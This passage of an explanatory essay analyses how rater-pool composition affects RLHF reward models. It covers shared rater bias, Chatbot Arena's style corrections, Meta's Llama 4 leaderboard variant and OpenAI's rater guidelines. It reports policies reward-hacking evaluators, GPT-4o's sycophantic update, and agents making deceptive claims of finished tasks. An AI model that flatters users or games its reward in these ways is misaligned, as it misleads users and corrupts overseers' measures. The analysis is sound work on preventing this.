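Here *q* is the answer's true quality, *c* is the shared bias and *u* is the idiosyncrasy of rater *j*. If the three terms are independent, the average score from *n* raters has the variance

$$V_q + V_c + \frac{V_u}{n}$$

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows.

The author's own illustration shows what this means for a policy that searches for high scores. All three terms follow normal distributions, with a variance of 1 for quality, 0.25 for shared bias and 1 for each rater's idiosyncrasy. A model writes 1,000 answers, and the panel's average score picks the winner. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so each term contributes

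$$3.24 \times \frac{\text{variance of that term in the panel's average}}{\sqrt{V_q + V_c + V_u/n}}$$

to the winning score.

| Panel | Winner's score | True quality | Shared error | Idiosyncratic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 raters | 3.97 | 2.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 40 raters | 3.66 | 2.87 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited raters | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 40 raters, half of them without the shared bias | 3.38 | 3.11 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

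Going from 4 raters to 40 nearly eliminates the idiosyncratic error and improves the winning answer, but the shared error rises from 0.66 to 0.72. Some answers win with four raters because they happen to suit those four people. That luck matters less with 40 raters, so real quality and the shared bias both have more influence on which answer wins.

Recruiting raters with different biases helps far more than recruiting more raters with the same bias. Replacing half of the 40 raters with people who lack the shared bias cuts the shared error to 0.19. Four raters without the bias would choose as well as an unlimited number who have it.

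Whether an error counts as shared depends on the pool. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, one vendor's raters gave firmer verdicts than another's. A developer that uses only the first vendor can't average out that firmness by adding more of its raters, but using 10 vendors can average it out if the others lean in different directions.

Working conditions could also create a shared bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that prolonged stress may change what raters reward, and that people working under the same conditions may change in the same direction. They have not yet tested this. If they are right, replacing exhausted raters with new ones on the same schedule would help only until the new raters were exhausted too.

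### Rotation and old ratings

Suppose a developer hires four raters, trains the policy on their judgments, then replaces them with four new ones, continuing until it has used 10 groups. If it trains each reward model on all the ratings collected so far, the last one is trained on ratings from 40 people. Their individual tastes largely cancel out, as they would in a single panel of 40.

If the developer discards the old ratings each time it changes panels, every reward model reflects the tastes of only four people. A trick that pleased the first panel may fail with the second, but the policy can then learn what pleases the second. The expected idiosyncratic error is 0.66 in every round. Very rapid rotation could be an exception, because a policy that changes only slightly under each panel would keep some influence from all of them.

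The shared bias stays the same through all 10 rounds under either arrangement, so the policy can still learn to exploit it when raters are rotated.

When a developer changes the rater pool to remove a bias the old raters shared, keeping their ratings can preserve that bias. For example, if the new raters don't overvalue length but 80% of the training data comes from people who did, the reward model will still learn most of the old preference. The developer would need to discard or re-rate the old comparisons in which length could have decided the outcome, and keep the rest to average out individual tastes.

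### Why disagreement doesn't reveal a shared bias

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze the same problem for panels of AI judges. They express the value of a panel as the number of judges with fully independent errors that would do equally well:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0.2 in the illustration above, because shared bias contributes 0.25 to each rater's total error variance of 1.25. Forty raters are therefore equivalent to only about 4.5 independent ones, and no panel could be equivalent to more than five.

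Measuring how much raters disagree does not detect a bias they all share, because disagreement depends only on each rater's idiosyncrasies. If every rater adds two points for length, the differences between their scores stay the same. Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel's scores alone cannot identify a shared error, because the same scores would result if longer answers really were better. To detect one, a developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as a fact-check or an answer key.

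That outside measure also has errors. If a researcher's verdict is the standard and the researcher misjudges an answer, the whole panel appears to have made the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside measures with unrelated errors solves this problem, because random mistakes in one will not match those in the other. An automatic check and an expert would be a better pair than two researchers who trained together.

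For a fixed panel, their upper limit on how far the winner's score can exceed its quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers searched. In the illustration with 40 raters, searching a million answers instead of 1,000 raises the shared error in the winning answer from 0.72 to about 1.08.

### Experiments with several AI judges

The most direct tests of whether several judges are harder to exploit than one have used models instead of people. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained groups of reward models and combined their scores. Policies trained against the combined score exploited it less than policies trained against a single model. Groups whose members were pretrained separately, pretraining being the initial stage of learning from text, did better than groups whose members differed only in their later training. Some exploits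 still worked against every group because all the members of a group made similar errors.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in a policy that solved school mathematics problems. Several models evaluated its solutions, and its accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the policy found solutions that fooled the evaluators in general, so their combined score kept rising while accuracy fell, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

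These results match the theory in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which shows that if each reward model's errors are unbiased, a policy trained against their average approaches the best achievable quality at a rate of 1/√*n*. Quadrupling the number of models therefore roughly halves the remaining gap. The guarantee doesn't cover errors the models share. Human raters may differ from each other more than these models do, so the experiments don't show how large the shared error would be in a human panel.

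### What held-out raters can detect

Held-out raters can show whether a policy has learned the tastes of its training raters. In the illustration with four raters, the winning answer scores 3.97 with the original panel but would average 3.31 with a new one. The drop of 0.66 is the idiosyncratic error. The answer's true quality is 2.65, so the new raters still overrate it by 0.66 because they share the old raters' bias.

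The test becomes more misleading as the original panel grows. An answer chosen by 40 raters scores 3.66 with them and about 3.59 with new raters. A developer could conclude from this close match that the ratings are sound, although the answer's true quality is 2.87.

InstructGPT passed this kind of test, since held-out raters also preferred its outputs to GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues then divided the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested each on the remaining group. The reward models predicted held-out raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters they had trained on.

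The difference of 2.8 percentage points suggests that the reward models had learned only a few of the raters' individual tastes. Replacing InstructGPT's raters with similar people would therefore probably have changed little.

The test with held-out raters was weaker at detecting biases they shared with the training raters. Both groups came from the same vendors, although the held-out raters had not taken the screening test. Their approval shows that InstructGPT's appeal did not depend on that screening. If people recruited through those vendors tended to trust confident answers, both groups would have rewarded confidence, and the accuracy figures would look just as good.

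### When a few people supply most of the data

Individual tastes can matter more when a handful of people produce most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of language questions written by paid workers. They found that BERT, an early language model, could often identify a question's writer. On CommonsenseQA, its scores for identifying the five most prolific writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

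The researchers then tested BERT on questions by writers whose work was missing from its training data. On OpenBookQA, where one person had written 24% of the questions, accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points compared with a random split of the data. Difficulty alone did not explain the drop, because in a related test on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, adding a few questions by a missing writer to the training data raised accuracy on the rest of that person's questions by 10 to 20 points.

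The third dataset, MNLI, had about 400,000 examples from 380 people, and the writers' identities mattered much less. Geva and colleagues suggest that its size and more even distribution of work explain this. They did not vary these two factors separately, so their experiments don't show how much the number of people mattered.

These workers wrote sentences, which reveal far more about a person than a choice between two answers. The InstructGPT result is better evidence about ratings, and the effect there was much smaller. But the sentence-writing study still supports two precautions for rating projects. Developers can cap the share of ratings any one person supplies and test reward models on ratings from people who contributed nothing to the training data.

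### How a slight shared taste becomes a habit

Language models' overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate" may come from a bias too small for any one rater to notice. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue thousands of scientific abstracts. Only one version had been trained on human preferences. It used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other version.

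The two versions also differed in other parts of their training, so the researchers tested human preferences directly. They created pairs of abstracts from the same keywords and matched them for length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that the preference-trained model favored, and the other contained few. They excluded the most notorious words, including "delve", in case participants recognized them as signs of AI writing.

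Researchers recruited 400 people in African and Southeast Asian countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they removed 187 people who failed attention checks, rushed or rated too few pairs of abstracts, 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

A preference that slight is hard to detect in a small sample. Chance typically shifts a percentage by about five points with 100 ratings, but by less than one point with 4,039. Adding similar raters therefore reduces random error but also gives a reward model enough data to learn the bias.

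Training can then magnify a small preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096. With the 2020 summarization project's penalty strength of 0.05, a fully optimized policy would multiply the odds of the favored version by nearly seven. Meta's training method and settings differed, so this only illustrates the scale of the effect.

Juzek and Ward don't know why participants had this preference. Age or dialect could explain it, in which case a more varied pool, one of the remedies they suggest, should help. But people skimming an unfamiliar abstract may also treat certain words as a sign of quality, and new raters from anywhere would probably do the same if they had to skim. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no comparison group from other regions.

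Participants chose the abstract with more of the favored words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. They may have started to recognize the word as typical of AI. The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data and say it needs further testing. If it is real, some shared tastes may fade as people learn to recognize the exploit.

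### A wider pool that made the reward model worse

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the size of a rater pool. The raters were people recruited online, who compared the movements of simulated robots. The researchers trained reward models on judgments from 10, 25, 50 or all 100 of them, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. They then used each reward model to train a policy and measured how well the policy controlled the robot.

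With an ordinary reward model, the robots performed worse as the pool grew. The three-term formula doesn't predict this, because spreading the same number of ratings over more people should reduce the influence of any one person's taste. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to differences in the standards raters applied. On a hopping task, for example, some seemed to care more about a stable gait and others about moving forward quickly, and a single reward model could only learn a compromise between the two.

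The researchers also built a reward model with four specialized parts and a component that sets each part's weight for a given movement. This model's results barely changed with the size of the rater pool. With all 100 raters, it averaged 84.3 on the walking, running and hopping tasks, compared with 77.4 for the best single reward model. With 10 raters, the two scored nearly the same.

The experiment shows that adding raters can lower the quality of a reward model when the raters disagree about the goal. It doesn't test whether a wider pool would stop a policy from gaming its raters, because the policies learned from a fixed collection of recorded movements and had little opportunity to discover new exploits.

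### The cost of losing experienced raters

New raters also need training. If a newcomer's idiosyncratic errors are typically twice as large as an experienced rater's, their variance is four times as large, so it takes the average of four newcomers' ratings to match the precision of one experienced rater. Frequent rotation could leave a pool permanently at the noisy stage that buyers of commercial ratings expect in the first weeks.

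Rotating raters also makes it harder to tell why standards have changed. When a developer repeats a comparison to check for drift, as OpenAI did in 2020, a shift in the results could come from the new raters or from a change in how everyone works. The developer can separate the two by having some old and new raters judge the same pairs.

The usual way to bring new raters up to standard can defeat the purpose of hiring them. An entrance exam like GopherCite's, which required agreement with the researchers, would exclude many people who saw a problem the researchers had missed.

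### When raters disagree for good reasons

Some disagreement among raters reflects real differences in what people want. *Diverging Preferences* examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In a sample of these disagreements, length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, and factual or other errors in only 14% and 24%.

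In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long, with a numbered list of factors to consider, and the other is 53 words. Someone could reasonably prefer the long answer if they want help thinking through the choice, or the short one if they are in a shop.

Developers often reduce such a split to a single majority label. Suppose 60% of people prefer the long answer. A majority of five randomly chosen raters will favor it 68% of the time, and a majority of 41 will favor it about 90% of the time. The larger panel makes a modest difference in taste look like near-unanimity, and a reward model trained on those labels will overstate how much people like length. The study found that standard reward models picked clear winners on divisive pairs, much as they did when raters agreed.

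Training on the actual share of votes avoids this exaggeration, but it can't distinguish a 60–40 split from a weak preference that everyone shares. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict both an answer's average appeal and how widely opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling all the scores and the spread of opinion leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The method therefore adds rough labels for whether each answer clears a low and a high quality threshold.

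This approach beat standard reward models on four datasets and improved the policies trained with it. But the threshold labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so the new reward model could inherit any bias in them. A developer worried about exploits would want to set at least some of the thresholds by checking answers independently.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers can also change a pool by dropping unreliable raters. In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, described earlier, raters scored how harmful each user prompt was on a scale from 0 to 100. Filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

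In the analysis, the 13-point shift in average ratings is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, although the abstract describes it as the effect of filtering. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The less consistent raters were also more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating.

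The stricter verdicts may not have been better. The researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. A careful rater who distinguished mild requests from severe ones within a theme could also look inconsistent, so filtering by this measure might remove some of the most discerning raters.

Other results are harder to explain as careful judgment. In a separate dataset, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Random errors like these average out across enough raters, but the researchers are concerned that the errors in the harm ratings leaned in one direction.

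A developer can't easily screen out inconsistent raters when hiring, because age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's questions, with at least 20 other questions in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. These checks catch people who answer at random, but not someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". The researchers did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

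### Whose judgment the ratings represent

Whether a shared taste counts as a bias depends on what raters are for. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles, each calling for a different pool.

In what Coyne calls the extension model, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to review. On this view, it makes sense to select raters who agree with the researchers and replace those who don't, and a more diverse pool has no value in itself. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers said they were aligning it to their own preferences.

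Under the evidence model, raters supply information that the developer lacks. If the question is factual, the developer should look for raters with expertise, and perhaps some with varied experience who can recognize different kinds of harm. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the pool should resemble that community. Removing raters for disagreeing would then distort the result, because their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure.

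Under the authority model, raters have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They should be a random, representative sample, and the developer can't dismiss their verdict just because it disagrees. If such a group prefers longer answers after proper consideration, their preference counts as a decision rather than an error.

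Coyne recommends using different rater pools for different questions. For the toothache answers discussed earlier, dentists could check the dose while a broader group judged whether the explanation was clear. No single pool would then need to both represent the public and know the safe dose of paracetamol.

Guidelines also need to state the raters' role. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves open whose standard of harm applies. One rater might follow company policy, another their own view, and a third the public's likely opinion. Adding raters would not settle which standard to use, but a sentence in the guidelines could specify it.

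## Chatbot Arena: a large changing pool of voters and a correction for style

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can ask a question, compare two AI models' answers and vote for the better one. NVIDIA used more than 6,400 raters for HelpSteer3, while hundreds of thousands of people have voted on the Arena, most of them only for a short time. Despite this turnover, voters kept favoring longer answers. The operators corrected the scores in response but gave voters no new instructions.

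LMSYS, a research organization, opened the site in 2023. The operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena.

### How votes become a ranking

Visitors to the site ask their own questions and get answers from two unnamed models. They can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and then they see the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for comparisons because it is hard to get so many people to apply one grading standard. Voters therefore have no guidelines on how to weigh accuracy against length or tone.

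The operators rank models with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving one score to each model instead of each answer and fitting the scores to all the votes. On the published scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the comparisons that have a clear winner.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted 491,867 voter identifiers in about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one person may have several. In the study's main sample, the 6% of identifiers that appeared over a month or longer accounted for 29% of the votes.

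Developers have good reason to please these voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls the Arena the de facto standard for comparing generative models, with great influence on the press and the AI industry. Developers can also study what voters like. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* of mid-2025, a company testing an unreleased model received the model's rating and could see up to 20% of the votes.

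### The correction of August 2024

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS asked why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. It suspected that voters were rewarding style, so it measured four features of each answer: length in tokens, and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total:

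$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

By this measure, 20 extra tokens count for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) and for much more between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). LMSYS rescaled the results and added them to the formula beside the strengths of the two models:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

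Here each β is a model's strength, each *z* is the rescaled difference in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The regression estimates the β and γ values together. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the length coefficient is positive, and models that usually write long answers get lower scores than they would without the correction.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
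|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length had by far the largest effect. If one unit of *z* is a standard deviation, as is usual, then an answer one unit longer than another from an equally strong model would win 56% of the time, an advantage worth about 43 points on the Arena's scale. One unit of extra bold text is worth only three points. Formatting looked more important when LMSYS left length out, probably because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long.

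The correction changed the overall ranking considerably:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini (xAI) | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when LMSYS corrected for formatting but only two when it corrected for length, although voters cared more about length. How far a model moves also depends on how it writes, and Claude 3 Opus presumably used less formatting than its rivals. LMSYS announced that Llama 3.1 405B had also risen substantially, but its figures put the model sixth both before and after the full correction. On harder prompts, the model rose from fourth to third.

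### Quality that goes with length

The regression can't separate voters' preference for length itself from their preference for useful extra text. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

If each unit of extra length added 0.10 to the log-odds of winning just because voters like longer answers, and 0.15 because the content was better, the regression would estimate a coefficient of 0.25 and remove the whole effect. A model whose answers were always one unit longer than its rivals' would lose 43 points, including 26 it had earned through better content. LMSYS acknowledged this limit and hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

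The correction also doesn't remove the appeal of qualities that the four features don't measure, such as a confident tone, and it doesn't help when voters miss a false statement. Chiang and colleagues found that votes agreed well with expert judgments, but Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If voters had only two options, 48% agreement would be no better than chance, but they have four. Surge AI sells human ratings, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable.

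### Llama 4 and the taste for cheerfulness

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025), at first took this to be the released model's rank, then added a correction. In its announcement, Meta had attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

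LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version of Llama 4. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoji. Surge AI says that when asked "what time is it?", the model replied with bulleted options, bold text and emoji, but never answered the question.

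Correcting for length and formatting moved the experimental version from second place to fifth. The released version came 32nd. Rankings are only a rough guide, because many models have similar scores, but the four features seem to explain little of the gap between the two versions. The experimental version may have been better at conversation, or voters may have liked something that LMSYS had not measured.

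In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have disclosed that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and announced that it would update its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not specifically forbidden customized versions and that Meta had labeled the model experimental. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a clearer rule for models listed before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena delists the model if the two differ.

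The operators also extended the correction to tone and emoji that April. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, counted emoji and used a Google model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the other features included, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. The extended correction lowered the experimental Llama 4 and xAI's Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7.

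The coefficient for emoji was −0.004, close to zero. Voters seem to have responded more to the enthusiasm in Llama 4's answers than to the emoji. Tone raises the same difficulty as length, since a friendly answer may also be a better one.

### Choosing the best of many private variants

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. A developer could test several variants, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard.

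*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of how much luck could contribute to scores, using two identical submissions of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference was within the margin of error. That is correct, since a gap that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can keep the higher score benefits from this error.

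If 27 variants are identical, the best of their scores will on average be about two standard errors too high. In the Cohere test, where the standard error was about 11 points, that is about 22 points. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would make each score more precise. Singh and colleagues had simulated variants that differed in quality and found much larger gains, although their paper gives two figures, about 50 points for 20 variants and about 100 for 10. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much variation in quality the researchers had assumed.

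LMArena also argued that the luck disappears as new people vote, so any substantial lasting gain must come from a better model. New votes do remove the luck, but the conclusion assumes that voters prefer one variant to another only because it is better. If a developer picks the most cheerful of 27 variants and new voters also like cheerfulness, their votes will keep its score high.

Developers can also train on Arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that a language model judges this 500-question test, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have favored the model as much.

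Singh and colleagues wanted the operators to publish every score and limit each developer to a small number of private variants, such as three at a time. LMArena did neither. It said that all developers could test multiple variants if it had capacity, and in September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, still allows multiple private variants, and Arena sends their results only to the developer.

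### What changed as voters came and went

The preference for longer answers changed little. The length coefficient was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, though the two estimates may share many votes and the later one also accounted for tone. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, based on votes from April to July 2025, also found the style coefficients fairly stable. Voter turnover can average out individual quirks, but apparently either the new voters shared the earlier voters' taste for length or longer answers continued to be more useful.

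Voters became harder to satisfy. Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed pairs of models whose versions never changed and found that the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Changes in the questions and the website did not account for the trend.

Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. A likely reason is that everyone had become used to better AI. So new voters don't necessarily bring an independent standard, because they may have had much the same experience as the people they replace.

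Voters' choices between the two answers were steadier than their use of "both are bad". In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu adjusted each model's results using pairs that did not include it, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. A developer collecting ratings over a long period should therefore trust comparisons more than verdicts such as "acceptable", or have raters keep judging a few unchanged models as a reference.

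### Corrections through 2026

Style-corrected scores had become the default by August 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the operators returned the search leaderboard to uncorrected scores that month because style affected votes on search answers differently. In September they began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, though this may miss a voter who always picks the longer answer. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* still listed the style-corrected ranking as the default for text.

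The operators continued to find new biases. In March 2026 they began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favored the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company. In May the operators added a term for each bias to the regression. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, which was not among the Arena's original four features.

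In June 2026 Arena opened a leaderboard for AI agents that relies less on votes. It uses signs that people's work with the agents succeeded or failed, such as a user downloading a file or trying again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task.

Some of these measures also had faults. Arena's original steerability score counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so an agent had more chances to score if it made more mistakes and earned no credit if it got everything right. Arena changed the score in September to count every turn it could judge.

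## Contract raters at OpenAI, Google and xAI, 2024 to 2026

Companies rarely announce changes to the work of the people they pay to rate their models, so most of what outsiders know about recent changes at OpenAI, Google and xAI comes from a few company statements, leaked documents and interviews with raters, some of them anonymous. OpenAI's raters received instructions meant to counter flattery, a known exploit. The changes at Google and xAI seem to have had more to do with speed, cost and the range of subjects that raters could cover.

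### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model was noticeably more flattering, fueled users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. The company then made two repairs that involved no new ratings. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

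The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering reply and the users' votes add two. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the votes have the rest, flattery lowers the reply's combined score by 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, flattery raises the score by 0.2 points, even though the points from each signal are unchanged.

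OpenAI did not explain how much of its main reward signal came from contract raters. If most of it did, the raters could have penalized flattery as firmly as before while the model still learned to flatter. Rewriting their guidelines would then have done little unless OpenAI also restored the weight of their ratings in training.

Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The trial users probably enjoyed agreeable answers as much as the people whose votes had helped train the model.

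OpenAI later said the decision was wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to experts' hands-on impressions, and block a release over such behavior even when user trials looked good. Its published list of improvements did not include new guidelines for contract raters.

### What Project Lily's raters reward

More than a year later, the news site 404 Media obtained some of the guidelines OpenAI's contractors were using. On September 14, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve the model's replies. The report draws on instruction guides, Slack channels, user prompts, the rating system and an interview with someone who works with the prompts.

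For each task, the rater reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies. Writing the summary first gives the rater a standard for judging the replies. OpenAI's raters in 2020 similarly wrote down what a summary meant to them before they read the original post. A rater who has written "wants to know whether the plan is realistic" is less likely to be satisfied by praise for the plan.

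The internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. But one guide describes an excellent reply as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". These aims can conflict, because flattering users and claiming to share their feelings are easy ways to sound warm.

Suppose a user is rejected for a job after three interviews and wants help with an angry email to the manager. One reply begins "I know exactly how that feels, and you have every right to be furious", then polishes the email. It is warm, but it claims a human experience and encourages something the user may regret. Another reply lists four reasons not to send the email. It avoids both faults but could seem cold to someone who is upset.

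A better reply would acknowledge the disappointment in a sentence and suggest waiting a day. If the model hasn't written that reply, the rater has to decide whether coldness or flattery is worse. The guide also lists understanding the user's intent and giving accurate help as qualities of an excellent reply, but it doesn't rank them against warmth. If most raters choose the first reply, the reward model may learn to favor claims of shared feeling, which the guides are supposed to discourage.

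Raters may also reward warmth with little encouragement, since Chatbot Arena's voters favored very positive answers without any guidelines. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by having raters score warmth, flattery and human-like claims separately, as DeepMind had raters do with each of Sparrow's rules. It could then lower the scores of replies that are warm only because they flatter the user.

The leaked documents do not show that OpenAI wrote these guides because of GPT-4o. They came to light almost 17 months after the rollback, and the company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy at the time of the faulty update. The documents also do not show whether the guides worked. Testing that would require ratings from before and after the instruction on flattery, and a comparison of models trained on each set.

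Real conversations have advantages over prompts that raters invent. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Raters who see such conversations can judge flattery where it could do harm. They may also recognize it more easily than the user did, because the praise was meant for someone else.

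Raters sometimes also see a summary of the user's "memories", information ChatGPT has kept from earlier conversations. OpenAI had found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. The summary may help a rater notice when a reply repeats the user's known opinions.

The conversations a rater sees may not be typical, however. Contractors choose their tasks from a dashboard and must escalate any that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. Some of the conversations in which flattery is most dangerous may therefore leave the ordinary rating queue, and Cox does not report whether anyone rates them afterward.

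OpenAI told 404 Media that it filters personal information out of conversations, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Contractors do not see usernames. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

### Raters who use AI to do the rating

Eight days after the first report, Cox (2026) published *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, for which he spoke to three people working on various OpenAI projects. According to an internal document, these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI in their work. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

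Mercor, which employed two of the three workers, confirmed that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Neither Mercor nor the workers said how many people had been dismissed, so the share of ratings affected is unknown.

Even a small share could make a large rater pool much less independent. Imagine that *n* raters score the same answer and their errors are unrelated and typically the same size. Now a fraction *a* of them submit the verdict of one AI model, whose errors are as large as a person's. The average of their scores is then only as precise as the average from this many independent raters:

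$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{1}{\frac{1-a}{n} + a^2}$$

If 10% of 1,000 raters copy the model, the pool is equivalent to about 92 independent raters. Expanding the pool to 10,000 with the same share copying raises that number only to 99, because 1,000 people would then submit the same mistake. If 3% copy the model, the original pool is equivalent to about 535 independent raters.

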